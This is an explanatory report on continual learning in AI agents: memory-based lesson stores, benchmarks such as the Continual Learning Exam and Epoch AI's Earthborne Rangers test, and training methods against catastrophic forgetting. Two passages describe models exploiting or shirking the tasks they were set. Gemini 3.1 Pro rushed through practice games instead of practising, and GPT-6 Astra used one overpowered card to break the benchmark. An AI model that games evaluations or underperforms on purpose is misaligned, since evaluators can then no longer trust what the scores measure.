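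Stronger models make this mistake too, as *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) found with Claude Opus 5. In one game, the action that brings two markers together on level 4 moves them the opposite way on level 5, and the direction reverses again on level 6. In all three runs, the model carried the old direction from level 4 into level 5. Saving the fact that the direction can change then proved more useful than saving the latest correct direction. In two runs, Opus 5 rewrote its script to make the direction a setting it supplied each time, and it found the right one within a few moves on level 6. In the third run, it only corrected the stored direction, so it made the same mistake again on level 6.

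### The same bank customers, four times

Agents in real jobs often get feedback after they finish a task, such as when a customer accepts a solution or a colleague corrects a draft before sending it. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested whether an agent can learn from such feedback. The memory system they tested, Spark, is made by their employer, The Memory Company.

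The agent handles 97 requests from simulated bank customers and has to find the bank's policies in about 700 documents. A program checks whether the agent has made the right changes to the bank's database. The agent works through all 97 requests in each of four rounds. After each conversation, it writes a rule for what to do in a given situation, and it can search these rules in later conversations.

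In one condition, the agent finds out only whether it succeeded. In another, it also receives the correct sequence of actions after a failure. A control agent searches the policy documents but keeps no lessons. In a further experiment, each model reads the finished rules that the other built from corrections, but does not add to them.

| Model | Source of lessons | Average success | Tasks solved at least once | Successes repeated in the next round |
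|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 | – |
| Mistral Large | Success or failure only | 10.3% | 16 | 88% |
| Mistral Large | Corrections after failure | 17.0% | 32 | 65% |
| Mistral Large | Rules written by Sonnet 5 | 28.9% | 51 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Corrections after failure | 39.7% | 62 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Rules written by Mistral Large | 31.4% | 46 | – |

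Mistral Large solved more tasks when it learned from corrections than when it learned from simple verdicts alone, but it repeated its successes less often. With corrections, it failed about a third of the tasks it had solved in the previous round, even though its lessons were still stored.

An obvious objection is that an agent that sees the correct answer and then gets the same task again only has to look the answer up. Tablan and colleagues reply that every conversation with the simulated customer is different, so the agent has to recognise when a rule applies. They add that rules written by one model helped the other. These points show that the agent did more than copy a transcript, but not that it could handle a new kind of request.

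The first round is a better test of whether lessons carry over to different tasks. By the time the agent reached the last of the 97 tasks, its store already contained lessons from most of the others. Yet in that round Mistral Large solved 9 tasks with corrections and 6 without memory, while Sonnet 5 solved 26 with corrections and 22 without memory. The researchers treat these differences as noise and suggest that the tasks have too little in common for lessons to carry over. The large gains therefore came from repeating the same requests.

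Mistral Large did better with Sonnet 5's rules than with its own, even in its final round, when it solved 23 tasks (24%). Sonnet 5 had solved 49 tasks that Mistral Large never solved alone, while Mistral Large had solved only 7 that Sonnet 5 never did. Mistral Large's rules still helped Sonnet 5, the stronger model. Using the other's rules, each model succeeded about 31% of the time on tasks that only the other had solved, although 7 tasks are too few for a precise estimate. An organisation could therefore keep its lessons when it changes models, or pool what many copies of an agent have learned.

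Each condition ran only once, and the feedback was always correct. A real customer might accept a wrong answer, and the agent would then save a bad lesson with confidence.

Other experiments show that lessons can help with new tasks that resemble earlier ones. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes an agent that drew lessons from failures on 16 training tasks. These lessons raised its success rate by 9 to 17 percentage points on 86 new tasks, which involved different customers and orders. The lessons helped only where the agent would otherwise have repeated the same kind of mistake.

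Agents still write worse lessons than people do. Another test, SkillLearnBench, compares four ways for agents to learn skills, using six models and 20 tasks. According to its *Leaderboard & Analysis* page, all four methods beat having no skills, but the best closed only about 45% of the gap between having no skills and having skills written by people.

### Five assignments in a row

The *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, tests agents on longer pieces of professional work. More than 50 specialists wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 jobs in 12 fields, including finance and healthcare. They also supplied 23,981 real working files. The agents use these files along with 19 simulated applications, such as email and shared drives, that keep their contents from one assignment to the next.

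In one task, a company uses an old version of an open-source processor design. In the first assignment, the agent compares the old version with the latest one and identifies which bug fixes affect the company's chips. It then investigates a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, and prepares the evidence for a security review. In the fifth assignment, it writes a notice for customers about two chips already on sale. The agent can reuse its list of fixes and its tests throughout, but it has to adapt them to each new purpose.

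An agent must pass each of the five assignments, or levels, to unlock the next. If it fails one, the task ends and the remaining levels count as failures. The agents work through the 120 tasks in a fixed order and keep their notes from one task to the next. Trial 1 allows one submission per assignment, and Trial 2 adds feedback and a second attempt.

*Continual Learning Exam* reports results for 17 combinations of model and harness, including these five:

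| Model and harness | Levels passed, Trial 1 | Levels passed, Trial 2 | Complete tasks, Trial 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 42.17% | 47.67% | 23.33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 27.00% | 40.17% | 19.17% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Hermes | 25.33% | 33.67% | 15.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 27.83% | 33.17% | 17.50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenClaw | 18.67% | 24.00% | 5.83% |

Sixteen of the 17 combinations did better in Trial 2, with a median improvement of 5.3 percentage points across all 17. Newer models did not always outperform older ones. With the same harness, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 30.67% of levels in Trial 2, three percentage points less than Gemini 3.7 Flash.

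### What the gates hide

It would be wrong to conclude from the headline figure that Opus 5 failed more than half the assignments it attempted. In Trial 2 it reached only 378 of the 600 levels and passed 286 of them, or 76%. The other 222 levels count as failures although the agent never saw them. Dividing the passes at each level by the number of tasks that reached it gives a clearer picture:

| Level | Tasks that reached it | Tasks that passed | Pass rate among those that reached it | Average number of requirements |
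|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 103 | 86% | 18.7 |
| 2 | 103 | 68 | 66% | 22.1 |
| 3 | 68 | 47 | 69% | 25.8 |
| 4 | 47 | 40 | 85% | 30.9 |
| 5 | 40 | 28 | 70% | 36.8 |

Opus 5 did worst on the second and third levels. Its pass rate at level 4 was high, possibly because the tasks that got that far were easier for it rather than because it had learned from the earlier assignments. Suppose an agent learns nothing, and half the tasks are easy, with a 95% chance of passing each level, while the other half are hard, with a 50% chance. Its pass rate on the remaining tasks would still rise from about 73% at level 1 to 79% at level 2 and 85% at level 3, because most of the hard tasks drop out early.

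The growing list of requirements has the opposite effect, since a submission has to meet all of them. If Opus 5 met each requirement independently and with the same probability at every level, its 86% at level 1 would imply about 74% at level 5. The actual figure was 70%, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way because there were only 40 tasks. Learning, easier surviving tasks and longer lists of requirements could all be affecting these rates, and the rates alone don't show how much each contributes.

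Skill at the first assignment does not fully explain how many tasks an agent completes, though. In Trial 2, Sonnet 5 in Claude Code and Qwen3.8-Max in Hermes each passed level 1 on 89 tasks, but Sonnet 5 went on to complete 23 tasks and Qwen3.8-Max only 3. Sonnet 5 may have made better use of its earlier work, or it may just be better at long assignments with many requirements.

### The missing comparison

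Nobody can tell how much of the 47.67% is due to lessons from earlier tasks without the separate run the paper calls for, in which memory is reset before each task. Opus 5 might have scored just as well with no memory of earlier tasks, or better if some of its notes were misleading.

That comparison would isolate only what an agent carries from one task to another. The exam's software could also test whether the first assignment in a task helps with the second, because it can start an agent at any level with the necessary files in place. Researchers could compare an agent that completed levels 1 and 2 itself with one that received only the finished files and began at level 3. If both did equally well, the experience of producing the files would have added nothing. This is a real possibility, because 88 of the 120 tasks refer to files from earlier levels, which an agent can reopen without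 remembering how it made them.

On the six models that ran in both harnesses, Hermes passed an average of 11.4 percentage points more levels than OpenClaw in Trial 2. Better memory could explain the difference, but so could better tools, better instructions or higher spending, since Hermes spent 1.7 times as much.

### How reliable is the grading?

Another AI agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, grades the submissions. On a sample of 732 requirements, it agreed with human graders 96.86% of the time. But the average level has 26.9 requirements, and one wrongly failed requirement is enough to reject a submission. If the grader's mistakes were independent and equally likely on every requirement, a perfect submission would pass with a probability of

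0.9686^26.9 ≈ 0.42

The true figure must be considerably higher. Under the same assumptions, a perfect agent would pass only about 55% of the first-level assignments in a single attempt, because these have 18.7 requirements on average, but Opus 5 passed 79% of them in Trial 1. So either the grader's mistakes cluster in a small number of submissions, and it rejects fewer good submissions than calculated, or it often passes requirements that people would fail, which makes the agents look better than they are.

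When the researchers had the grader assess 556 requirements three times each, it gave the same answer every time on 553 of them. So if it rejects an agent's correct work, resubmitting the same work would probably not change the verdict. The paper doesn't report how often the grader and the human graders agreed on whether a whole submission passed, although the exam's scores depend on that verdict. The sample also had only about 12 requirements per submission, fewer than half the exam's average.

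The paper also reports no scores for people taking the exam under the same rules, although specialists wrote and reviewed the tasks. Even a competent professional who missed one requirement out of 27 would fail the assignment and lose every later level of that task, so Opus 5's 47.67% could be far below such a person's score or fairly close to it.

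## Getting better at an unfamiliar game through practice

The *Continual Learning Exam* has no comparison run in which agents start every task with their memory reset. Epoch AI has made this kind of comparison using Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which a player explores a wilderness, gets past obstacles and pursues objectives over a long campaign. Its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test in which agents repeatedly play the opening of the campaign, and documents how the results and the test changed between July and October 2026.

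Ou and Burnham (2026) use a board game in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* because working out a game from scratch resembles learning a new job. They also see a safety problem with models that learn well, because companies test for dangerous abilities before release and such a model could acquire them afterwards.

The benchmark uses this game because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies during training. The game consists almost entirely of cards and text, so a model that reads images badly can still do well. It is also long and hard. The part in the benchmark takes an experienced person two to four hours, and mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs.

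### Eight games to practise, two that count

One playthrough covers the first five in-game days of a campaign that lasts 20 to 25. In that time a player can achieve 21 objectives, including missions, rewards and certain notable events. The agent has to discover what they are. Its instructions contain a condensed rulebook, an explanation of the scoring and a guide to its tools, which let it look up cards, see the map and plan routes. It can also consult the full rules and a list of differences between the digital and printed versions.

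A standard run consists of ten playthroughs, and the agent's score is the better of the last two. The agent is told this in advance, so it can use the first eight to experiment. Epoch AI now repeats the whole run five times for each model.

A playthrough is so long that the harness compacts the context several times. To keep specific facts, the agent has to write them in a folder of notes, and it decides for itself what to write down and when to correct the notes.

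### Thirty playthroughs without improvement

When Epoch AI launched the benchmark on 1 July, a run had either 10 or 30 playthroughs, and only the final fifth counted toward the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each played 30 times. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives that one experienced human player had achieved.

Ou and Burnham attribute the low scores mainly to a game mechanic called fatigue, which moves cards from the top of the player's deck to a separate stack. The day ends when the deck runs out, so a player who takes a lot of fatigue loses both useful cards and time. Before pursuing an objective, experts neutralise the creatures and obstacles that cause fatigue, using few resources, while the agents often went straight for the objective.

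| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Human expert | 0.6 | 15 |

These figures fit a simple formula. If a player has 24 cards for the day, draws one each round and loses another f to fatigue, the day lasts

rounds = 24 / (1 + f)

Halving the models' fatigue from 2.1 to 1.05 would lengthen their day from 7.7 rounds to 11.7. The agents did not learn the lesson in 30 playthroughs, although it was valuable and they could see the cards leaving their decks.

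The models also experimented very little. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Counting only the broadest choices (four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles), there are 32 types of deck. An agent with 24 practice games could have tried most of them, but each model used a single type in at least half of its practice games, and some never used another. Newer models did not experiment more. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as the later Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped practising after 20 playthroughs and ended the last four practice games as fast as it could to reach the ones that counted.

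The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but they did so from the first playthroughs, and Ou and Burnham found no sign that the ability to improve during a run had changed. They concluded that models remain fairly limited by what their training covered. They added that focused training would probably help with such games, and that someone might find a better way to run the agents. They saw no significant improvement in informal trials with code execution, Claude Code and Codex.

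### Advice from an expert

The scores might have stayed flat because the agents took poor notes. To test this, Ou and Burnham gave the agents a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. The agents achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives than in the ordinary ten-playthrough runs. If bad notes had been the only problem, the guide should have brought the agents much closer to the experienced player's score. The agents evidently had trouble applying good advice as well as producing it.

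In late July, Epoch AI replaced the guide with a more detailed one that recommends a specific deck and lists the steps to follow in the game. The new guide raised scores more than the first one had, probably because general advice, such as keeping fatigue low, still requires the agent to judge every situation, whereas a list of steps makes many of those judgments unnecessary. The second guide therefore tests whether agents can carry out a plan more than whether they can learn to make one.

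### Thirteen people play the same game

At launch, the human comparison was based on one expert's memory of a recent playthrough. Ou and Burnham guessed that a newcomer would achieve 0 to 8 objectives on a first attempt, usually towards the lower end. Epoch AI collected better evidence between 15 July and 15 August. It recruited 15 people from the benchmark creators' personal and professional networks, whose experience with games in general and with this one varied. Two dropped out early, leaving 13.

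The participants played through a text interface built on the same game engine as the agents' interface, with colours and boxes added to make it tolerable to use. They had almost exactly the same information as the agents and were strongly encouraged not to search the internet. Epoch AI paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for reaching 10 objectives, a level it labelled "better than AI", and another 25% for reaching 15. The best participant achieved all 21.

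The participants knew the benchmark's makers, so they were probably keener on such games than the general public. Thirteen players are also too few to estimate average human performance precisely. The study does show that a person can master this version of the game within the number of playthroughs the agents get.

Measuring how much practice helped required different methods for people and machines. For a model, Epoch AI runs a second experiment in which a fresh copy gets only two playthroughs and the instruction to score as high as possible at once. If B₂ is the better score of those two playthroughs, and B₁₀ is the better of the final two in a full run, the learning score is

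L = B₁₀ − B₂

Human participants can't be reset to forget the game, so Epoch AI instead measured their improvement by subtracting the better of their first two scores from the better of their final two. The participants knew those first two playthroughs didn't count, so they may have explored at the expense of points.

Suppose a woman achieves 4 objectives while exploring at the start and 12 at the end, so her learning score is 8. If she could have achieved 6 at the start by playing for points, the method used for models would have given her a learning score of 6 for the same amount of learning.

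Epoch AI doubts that this matters much, because beginners would do badly whatever their instructions, and its review of the games found no one who treated the early ones as throwaways. But a person can explore seriously and still score lower than they could have. Participants could also stop early if they announced that their next two playthroughs would count, so some may have practised less than the models did. These two effects bias the comparison in opposite directions and nobody knows how large they are, so it isn't safe to compare a human learning score with a model's.

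For the models, B₂ is the better result from the first two playthroughs, and an agent can use what it learned in the first during the second. L therefore measures what eight further playthroughs add and leaves out whatever the agent learned from the first.

### One overpowered card

In September GPT-6 Astra did far better than any model before it. Epoch AI's summary page *Benjamin Ou* describes a 7 October update in which Ou and Avery Yen reported that Astra had achieved a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single card. The card let it avoid much of the game's difficulty, including fatigue and the need to travel efficiently. Earlier models had played the same card without realising its potential. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called Astra's discovery a creative way to break the benchmark.

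Epoch AI had already banned the card on 22 September, removing it from the game and from every reference document the agent can read. Epoch AI considered the strategy legitimate, and its best human player had used it too, but the organization wanted to measure how well models learn the whole game rather than whether they find "one weird trick".

Epoch AI's ban on the strategy is sensible for future models, because once a single discovery produces a perfect score, the test can't show whether a model has mastered the rest of the game. One can still object that a good learner should find the strongest move, and that Epoch AI changed the rules only after a machine had won. The old result shouldn't be treated as a mistake, since Astra did find a strategy that earlier models had missed.

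The ban complicates comparisons with older models, whose scores predate it. Epoch AI reran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 without the card, and their published scores, like Astra's, now come from runs without it. The older scores are probably still comparable, because several leading models other than Astra scored about the same with and without the card.

The human scores also predate the ban, and at least the best one depended partly on the card, so it is unfair to compare that score with those of models playing without the card. Epoch AI reports that since Astra's release, leading models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best human. Its summary does not separate games with the card from games without it, so it is unclear how much of the improvement remains under the ban.

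### Starting skill and practice

A model's final score is the sum of what it could do almost immediately and what further practice added:

B₁₀ = B₂ + L

Suppose an older model scores 6 after two playthroughs and still 6 after ten, while a newer one scores 9 and then 12. The newer model's final score is double the older one's, but it already had half of that six-point lead after two playthroughs.

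For the models Epoch AI tested in July, L was either indistinguishable from zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained between two and three. These results overturn the July finding that practice made no difference. Opus 5.5 also gained more from its own practice than the July models did from the first expert guide, though this doesn't prove that its notes were better than the expert's, because the models differ.

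Five objectives are almost a quarter of the total, and probably more than luck. Suppose a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of three objectives. With five runs of each length, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of

3 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 1.9

On this assumption, chance could easily produce a gain of two but would rarely produce a gain of five. The smaller gains are more convincing when taken together, because several models had them.

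It is harder to say what Opus 5.5 learned, because Epoch AI does not specify the test setting in its account of the five-objective gain. It now tests new models with and without the card, and also with several agents working together. If the card was available, the gain could come largely from discovering it. If several agents worked together, the gain could come from trying more strategies at once. Epoch AI introduced the multi-agent harness because single agents kept repeating the same strategies. The harness lets a head agent play or delegate up to four games at a time, and keeps the scored games locked until all the practice games are over.

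Astra's jump probably owes more to starting skill than to practice. In July Epoch AI regarded achieving 10 objectives as better than any AI had done, and Astra then achieved all 21 on most attempts, a rise of at least 11. Even a learning score of five, the highest Epoch AI mentions, would account for less than half of that rise. A model that reasons well might recognise the card's power from its text before playing. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result also suggests starting skill, because it needed fewer actions than ARC Prize's human baseline and so can work out a small game very quickly. Only Astra's two-playthrough result with the card available would show how much practice contributed.

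Practice also seems to have stopped helping early. Epoch AI ran some models for 18 playthroughs and found that the extra games had little effect, so in September it dropped these longer runs to save money. A person who needs dozens of playthroughs to master the game would expect to keep improving. It is unclear whether a model that learns as well as Opus 5.5 would also keep improving.

### What the auditors found

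Epoch AI hired Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to review the first version of the test. In their report of 31 July, the auditors called the game "extremely well constructed" and identified a software bug, which Epoch AI fixed in August. They were much less satisfied with the benchmark as a test of continual learning. They thought the set-up held the agents back, so a poor result might reflect the harness more than the model.

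They observed that agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy and left contradictions in them. They suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction, and compacting only at natural breaks in the game. Epoch AI rejected all three suggestions because it wants to measure whether a model keeps its notes in order and copes with compaction unprompted. It found a proposal to use one compaction method for every model more appealing, but kept each company's own method because customers would normally use that one.

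The auditors also asked for runs without notes or compaction, to show what each contributes. Epoch AI considered this impractical, since a single playthrough requires several compactions, and offered its two-playthrough runs as an approximation. Those runs show whether more practice helps, but not whether the notes or the compaction is responsible. Agents can still take notes in a two-playthrough run, and in a ten-playthrough run they may benefit as much from the automatic summaries that compaction produces as from their own notes.

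Epoch AI's own figures support the auditors' main point. In August it compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction close to each model's limit. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the lower threshold, and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Changing this setting, which doesn't affect the model's weights, shifted the scores by about 2.8 and 2.5 objectives out of 21, as much as most of the learning scores reported since for eight rounds of practice.

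Epoch AI accepts that the benchmark probably understates how much models could learn, but defends it as a measure of how they perform "out of the box". That is useful to anyone who plans to give an agent a job without building special software for it. But the July result then supports a narrower claim than the title of Ou and Burnham's report, namely that those models did not improve with practice in a simple harness that left them to organise their own notes.

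The gains by October are harder to dismiss, because a harness that limits agents would tend to hide learning rather than create it. Epoch AI did change the instructions in the meantime. In August, for instance, it made clearer that agents must discover the objectives themselves. Such a change could raise scores in both the long and the short runs, so taking the difference between them removes at least part of its effect. Epoch AI also reports that more capable models now take better notes, which is consistent with a real improvement in learning.

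### A game the models already knew

Progress looks very different on *Slay the Spire*, a video game in which the player also builds a deck of cards and fights through a long series of encounters. The game came out nearly a decade ago, and models have been trained on a lot of text about it. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Ou and Chen, 2026) introduced SpireClimb, a benchmark that measures how often models win.

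Within six months, the best models went from barely beating the game to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the detailed results, including those for the sequel, which came out this year:

| Game and difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Top human players (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Slay the Spire*, basic | 98% | – | – |
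| *Slay the Spire*, hardest | 17% | 20% | 85% |
| *Slay the Spire 2*, hardest | 35% | – | 95% |

These win rates show that newer models play better than older ones, but they don't show whether any model played better in its fiftieth game than in its first.

Astra did better in the sequel than in the original, even though models have less information about the sequel, so knowledge of the original does not fully explain its results. This is partly because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. But Astra also did better relative to the best human players, winning about a fifth as often as they do in the original and more than a third as often in the sequel. Still, models have far more information about the sequel than about Earthborne Rangers.

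Practice can also help in Slay the Spire 2 if the harness organises the information the agent keeps. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes AgenticSTS, a system from Alaya Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions. For each decision, the system builds a short new prompt from the current game state, the relevant rules, summaries of previous runs and a library of tactical skills, instead of adding every move to a growing history.

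At the lowest difficulty, the agent won three games out of ten without any stored material and six out of ten with the skill library. The sample is so small that, if the library made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour nearly one time in five. People had also written the skills or generated them from templates, so the extra wins resemble the benefit of a strategy guide more than that of practice. For practice, the relevant comparison is between agents that kept learning from run to run, which reached difficulty levels 6 to 8, and agents that did not, which got no further than levels 2 to 4.

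## Changing the model itself after release

An agent that learns through notes or skill libraries depends on its harness to retrieve the right lesson each time. If its developer trained the weights on the same experience, the model could use the lesson without looking it up. But such training can damage abilities the model already has.

### Why new training damages old skills

A network with only two weights is enough to show the problem. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes

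y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In task A, both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 2. Training has settled on w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, which gives 2. In task B, x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0 and the correct output is 3. The network outputs 1, so training on task B raises w₁ until it reaches 3. w₂ stays at 1 because its input is 0, so it doesn't affect the output. When task A comes up again, the network outputs 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

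The network is big enough to get both tasks right, with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, and training on a mixture of the two would find those values. It forgot task A because the training that raised w₁ included no examples of task A to counteract the increase.

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network sums that involved adding 1, then sums that involved adding 2, and it lost the ability to do the first set. Language models forget in the same way. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights, and its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89%.

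That was a harsh test, because each training step repeated a single fact in different words. But Lin and colleagues point out that lessons from individual users are much like this. A correction from one customer is a small amount of data about a narrow subject, and training on such data is especially likely to damage the model's general abilities.

### Networks that stop learning

Training a network on one task after another can also make it worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), by Dohare, Hernandez Garcia and colleagues, demonstrates this in standard image-recognition networks and in reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the researchers turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks that each involved telling two kinds of object apart. A 2023 preprint of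 the work reported that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no hidden layers.

One known cause of lost plasticity is that some units come to output zero for every input, and training can no longer adjust them. Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation, which trains the network as usual but also tracks how much each unit contributes. It periodically gives a small fraction of the least useful units new random incoming weights. It also sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the reset units don't affect the output until training changes those weights. In the experiments, only methods that kept adding variety in this way preserved plasticity indefinitely.

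Richard Sutton, a co-author and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. They argue that because the world is far more complex than any agent, an agent's knowledge will always be approximate and need constant updating. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says the ideas behind continual backpropagation make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

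The 2024 experiments don't establish that, because they mainly measured whether networks could still learn new tasks, and the paper treats forgetting as a different problem. Replacing little-used units might make forgetting worse if one of them supports a rarely used but essential skill.

It is also unclear how much loss of plasticity matters for language models. Sutton and Dohare's slides, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, state that standard deep learning "does not work for continual learning", meaning that learning eventually slows to a very low level. But *What are the real problems of continual learning?* says that two common techniques, layer normalisation and weight decay, greatly reduce the problem, and that some researchers blame the abrupt switches between tasks in such experiments. Developers also put language models through several very different stages of training,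 which would fail if plasticity disappeared quickly. This shows that plasticity can survive a few stages, but not whether it would survive the thousands of updates a model might go through in years of use.

### Rehearsing the old material

The most direct remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. In the two-weight network, alternating between tasks A and B leads to w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, because whenever w₁ rises, the next example of task A lowers w₂.

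Replay takes more computation as experience accumulates. If a model rehearses every earlier task in full each time it learns a new one, learning 100 tasks takes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 rounds of training instead of 100. Developers can rehearse a sample instead, but then they have to choose what to protect. Lin and colleagues add that modern models go through many stages of training, so replay has to preserve both the knowledge from pre-training and the ability to follow instructions, which the model learns later.

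Replay also requires keeping the old examples. *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning in language models (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), lists storage and privacy as the main drawbacks. A company that trains on customers' conversations might have to store them for as long as it keeps updating the model.

### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no old examples once it has measured how important each weight was to the old task. During training on task B, it minimises

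L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the error on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value after training on task A. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how strongly a small change in that weight alters the network's predictions on task A. The sum therefore penalises changes to weights that are important for task A and lets the others change freely. The developer sets λ, which determines how much old skills count relative to new ones.

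In the two-weight network, both weights matter equally to task A, so F is 1 for each. With L_B = (w₁ − 3)² and λ = 2, the method minimises

(w₁ − 3)² + (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²

The minimum is at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The network now outputs 2 instead of 3 on task B and 3 instead of 2 on task A, so it is wrong on both. The penalty applies to each weight separately, so it doesn't account for the fact that lowering w₂ would make up for raising w₁. Larger networks can avoid such conflicts more easily, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues had some success with handwritten digits and a series of Atari games. But fewer weights remain free to change as the number of protected tasks grows.

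Another way to protect old skills is to freeze the original weights and add a separate module for each task. Chen and colleagues think this almost completely prevents forgetting but weakens transfer between tasks. The system also has to work out which module a new problem needs. The program-repair agent had the same difficulty with notes, and it did worse with a lesson from the wrong family than with no lesson.

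### Updating only a few weights

Many developers already adapt models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. But the adapter affects every input, so it can still interfere with old skills. In the trivia experiment by Lin and colleagues, the general-knowledge score fell by 71% with LoRA.

Their own method updates only the weights that the model uses for the new fact and seldom uses for other material. They replace part of one layer with a memory layer, a table of a million entries. It works much like attention, except that its keys and values are trainable weights. For each token, the layer runs four parallel searches and uses only the 32 best-matching entries from each.

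Updating every entry that the new material touches would still cause forgetting, because some of them do general work such as handling grammar. The method therefore gives each entry i a score:

s(i) = [c(i)/C] · log[(N + 1)/(n(i) + 1)]

Here c(i) is how many times the model reads the entry while processing the new batch of text, and C is the total number of reads. N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text (1,000 in the main experiments), and n(i) is the number of those batches in which the model reads the entry at least once.

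Suppose an entry accounts for 2% of the reads in the new batch, but the model also reads it in 999 of the 1,000 ordinary batches. Its score is 0.02 × log(1,001/1,000), or about 0.00002. Another entry accounts for only 0.5% of the reads, but the model reads it in just nine ordinary batches, so it scores 0.005 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.023. Training changes the second entry but not the first. When training on the trivia facts, Lin and colleagues updated only the 500 highest-scoring entries at each step. The general-knowledge score fell by 11%, and the model learned at least as many new facts as with the other methods.

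Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) reported more modest results from a replication in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*. They added memory layers to an existing model with half a billion weights and trained it on 60,000 four-choice medical exam questions. To detect forgetting, they tested it on trivia and measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower perplexity means better prediction).

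| Training method | Medical exam | Trivia | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| All weights | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

The sparse method forgot the least, but it also learned about half as much as the others, which could explain some of its advantage, though probably not all. LoRA gained 4.6 points on the exam and lost 6.3 on trivia. If its losses were proportional to its gains, it would have lost about 3.4 points on trivia for a gain of 2.5 on the exam. The sparse method gained 2.5 and lost 0.4.

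The method's results also depend on how it chooses entries. The result in the table comes from a new scoring rule, and with the original rule the same design gained only 0.2 points on the exam. Gupta and colleagues describe their study as work in progress on one small model, which scored only nine points above random guessing before training.

### A model as its own teacher

Fine-tuning usually trains a model to copy an expert's answers word for word, which can pull it away from how it would normally answer. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to do tasks unaided that it can already do when shown an example.

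The method uses the same model in two roles. The student sees only a question. The teacher also sees an expert's answer, along with an instruction to respond in its own words. The student writes a response, and at each token the software compares the probabilities the two assign to every possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The aim is to minimise

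L(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · log[π_θ(y | x) / π(y | x, c)]

where x is the question, c is the expert's answer, y is a possible response, and the two π terms are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give that response. Suppose only two responses are possible. If the student gives them 70% and 30% and the teacher gives them 20% and 80%, the loss is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.8), or about 0.58. It falls to zero when they agree. (In practice, a version with the two roles swapped worked better.)

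This method relies on in-context learning. On one task, a model with 7 billion weights chose the right software tool for 42% of requests on its own and for all of them when it could see an example. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than a model trained to copy the expert did, with a distance of 0.68 compared with 1.26 by the measure in the formula. The student therefore had less to change, which probably helps to protect its other skills.

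To test whether a model had learned new facts, Shenfeld and colleagues used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. They asked some questions directly about the articles and others that depended on the new facts without mentioning them, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Fully correct, direct questions | Correct, indirect questions |
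|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
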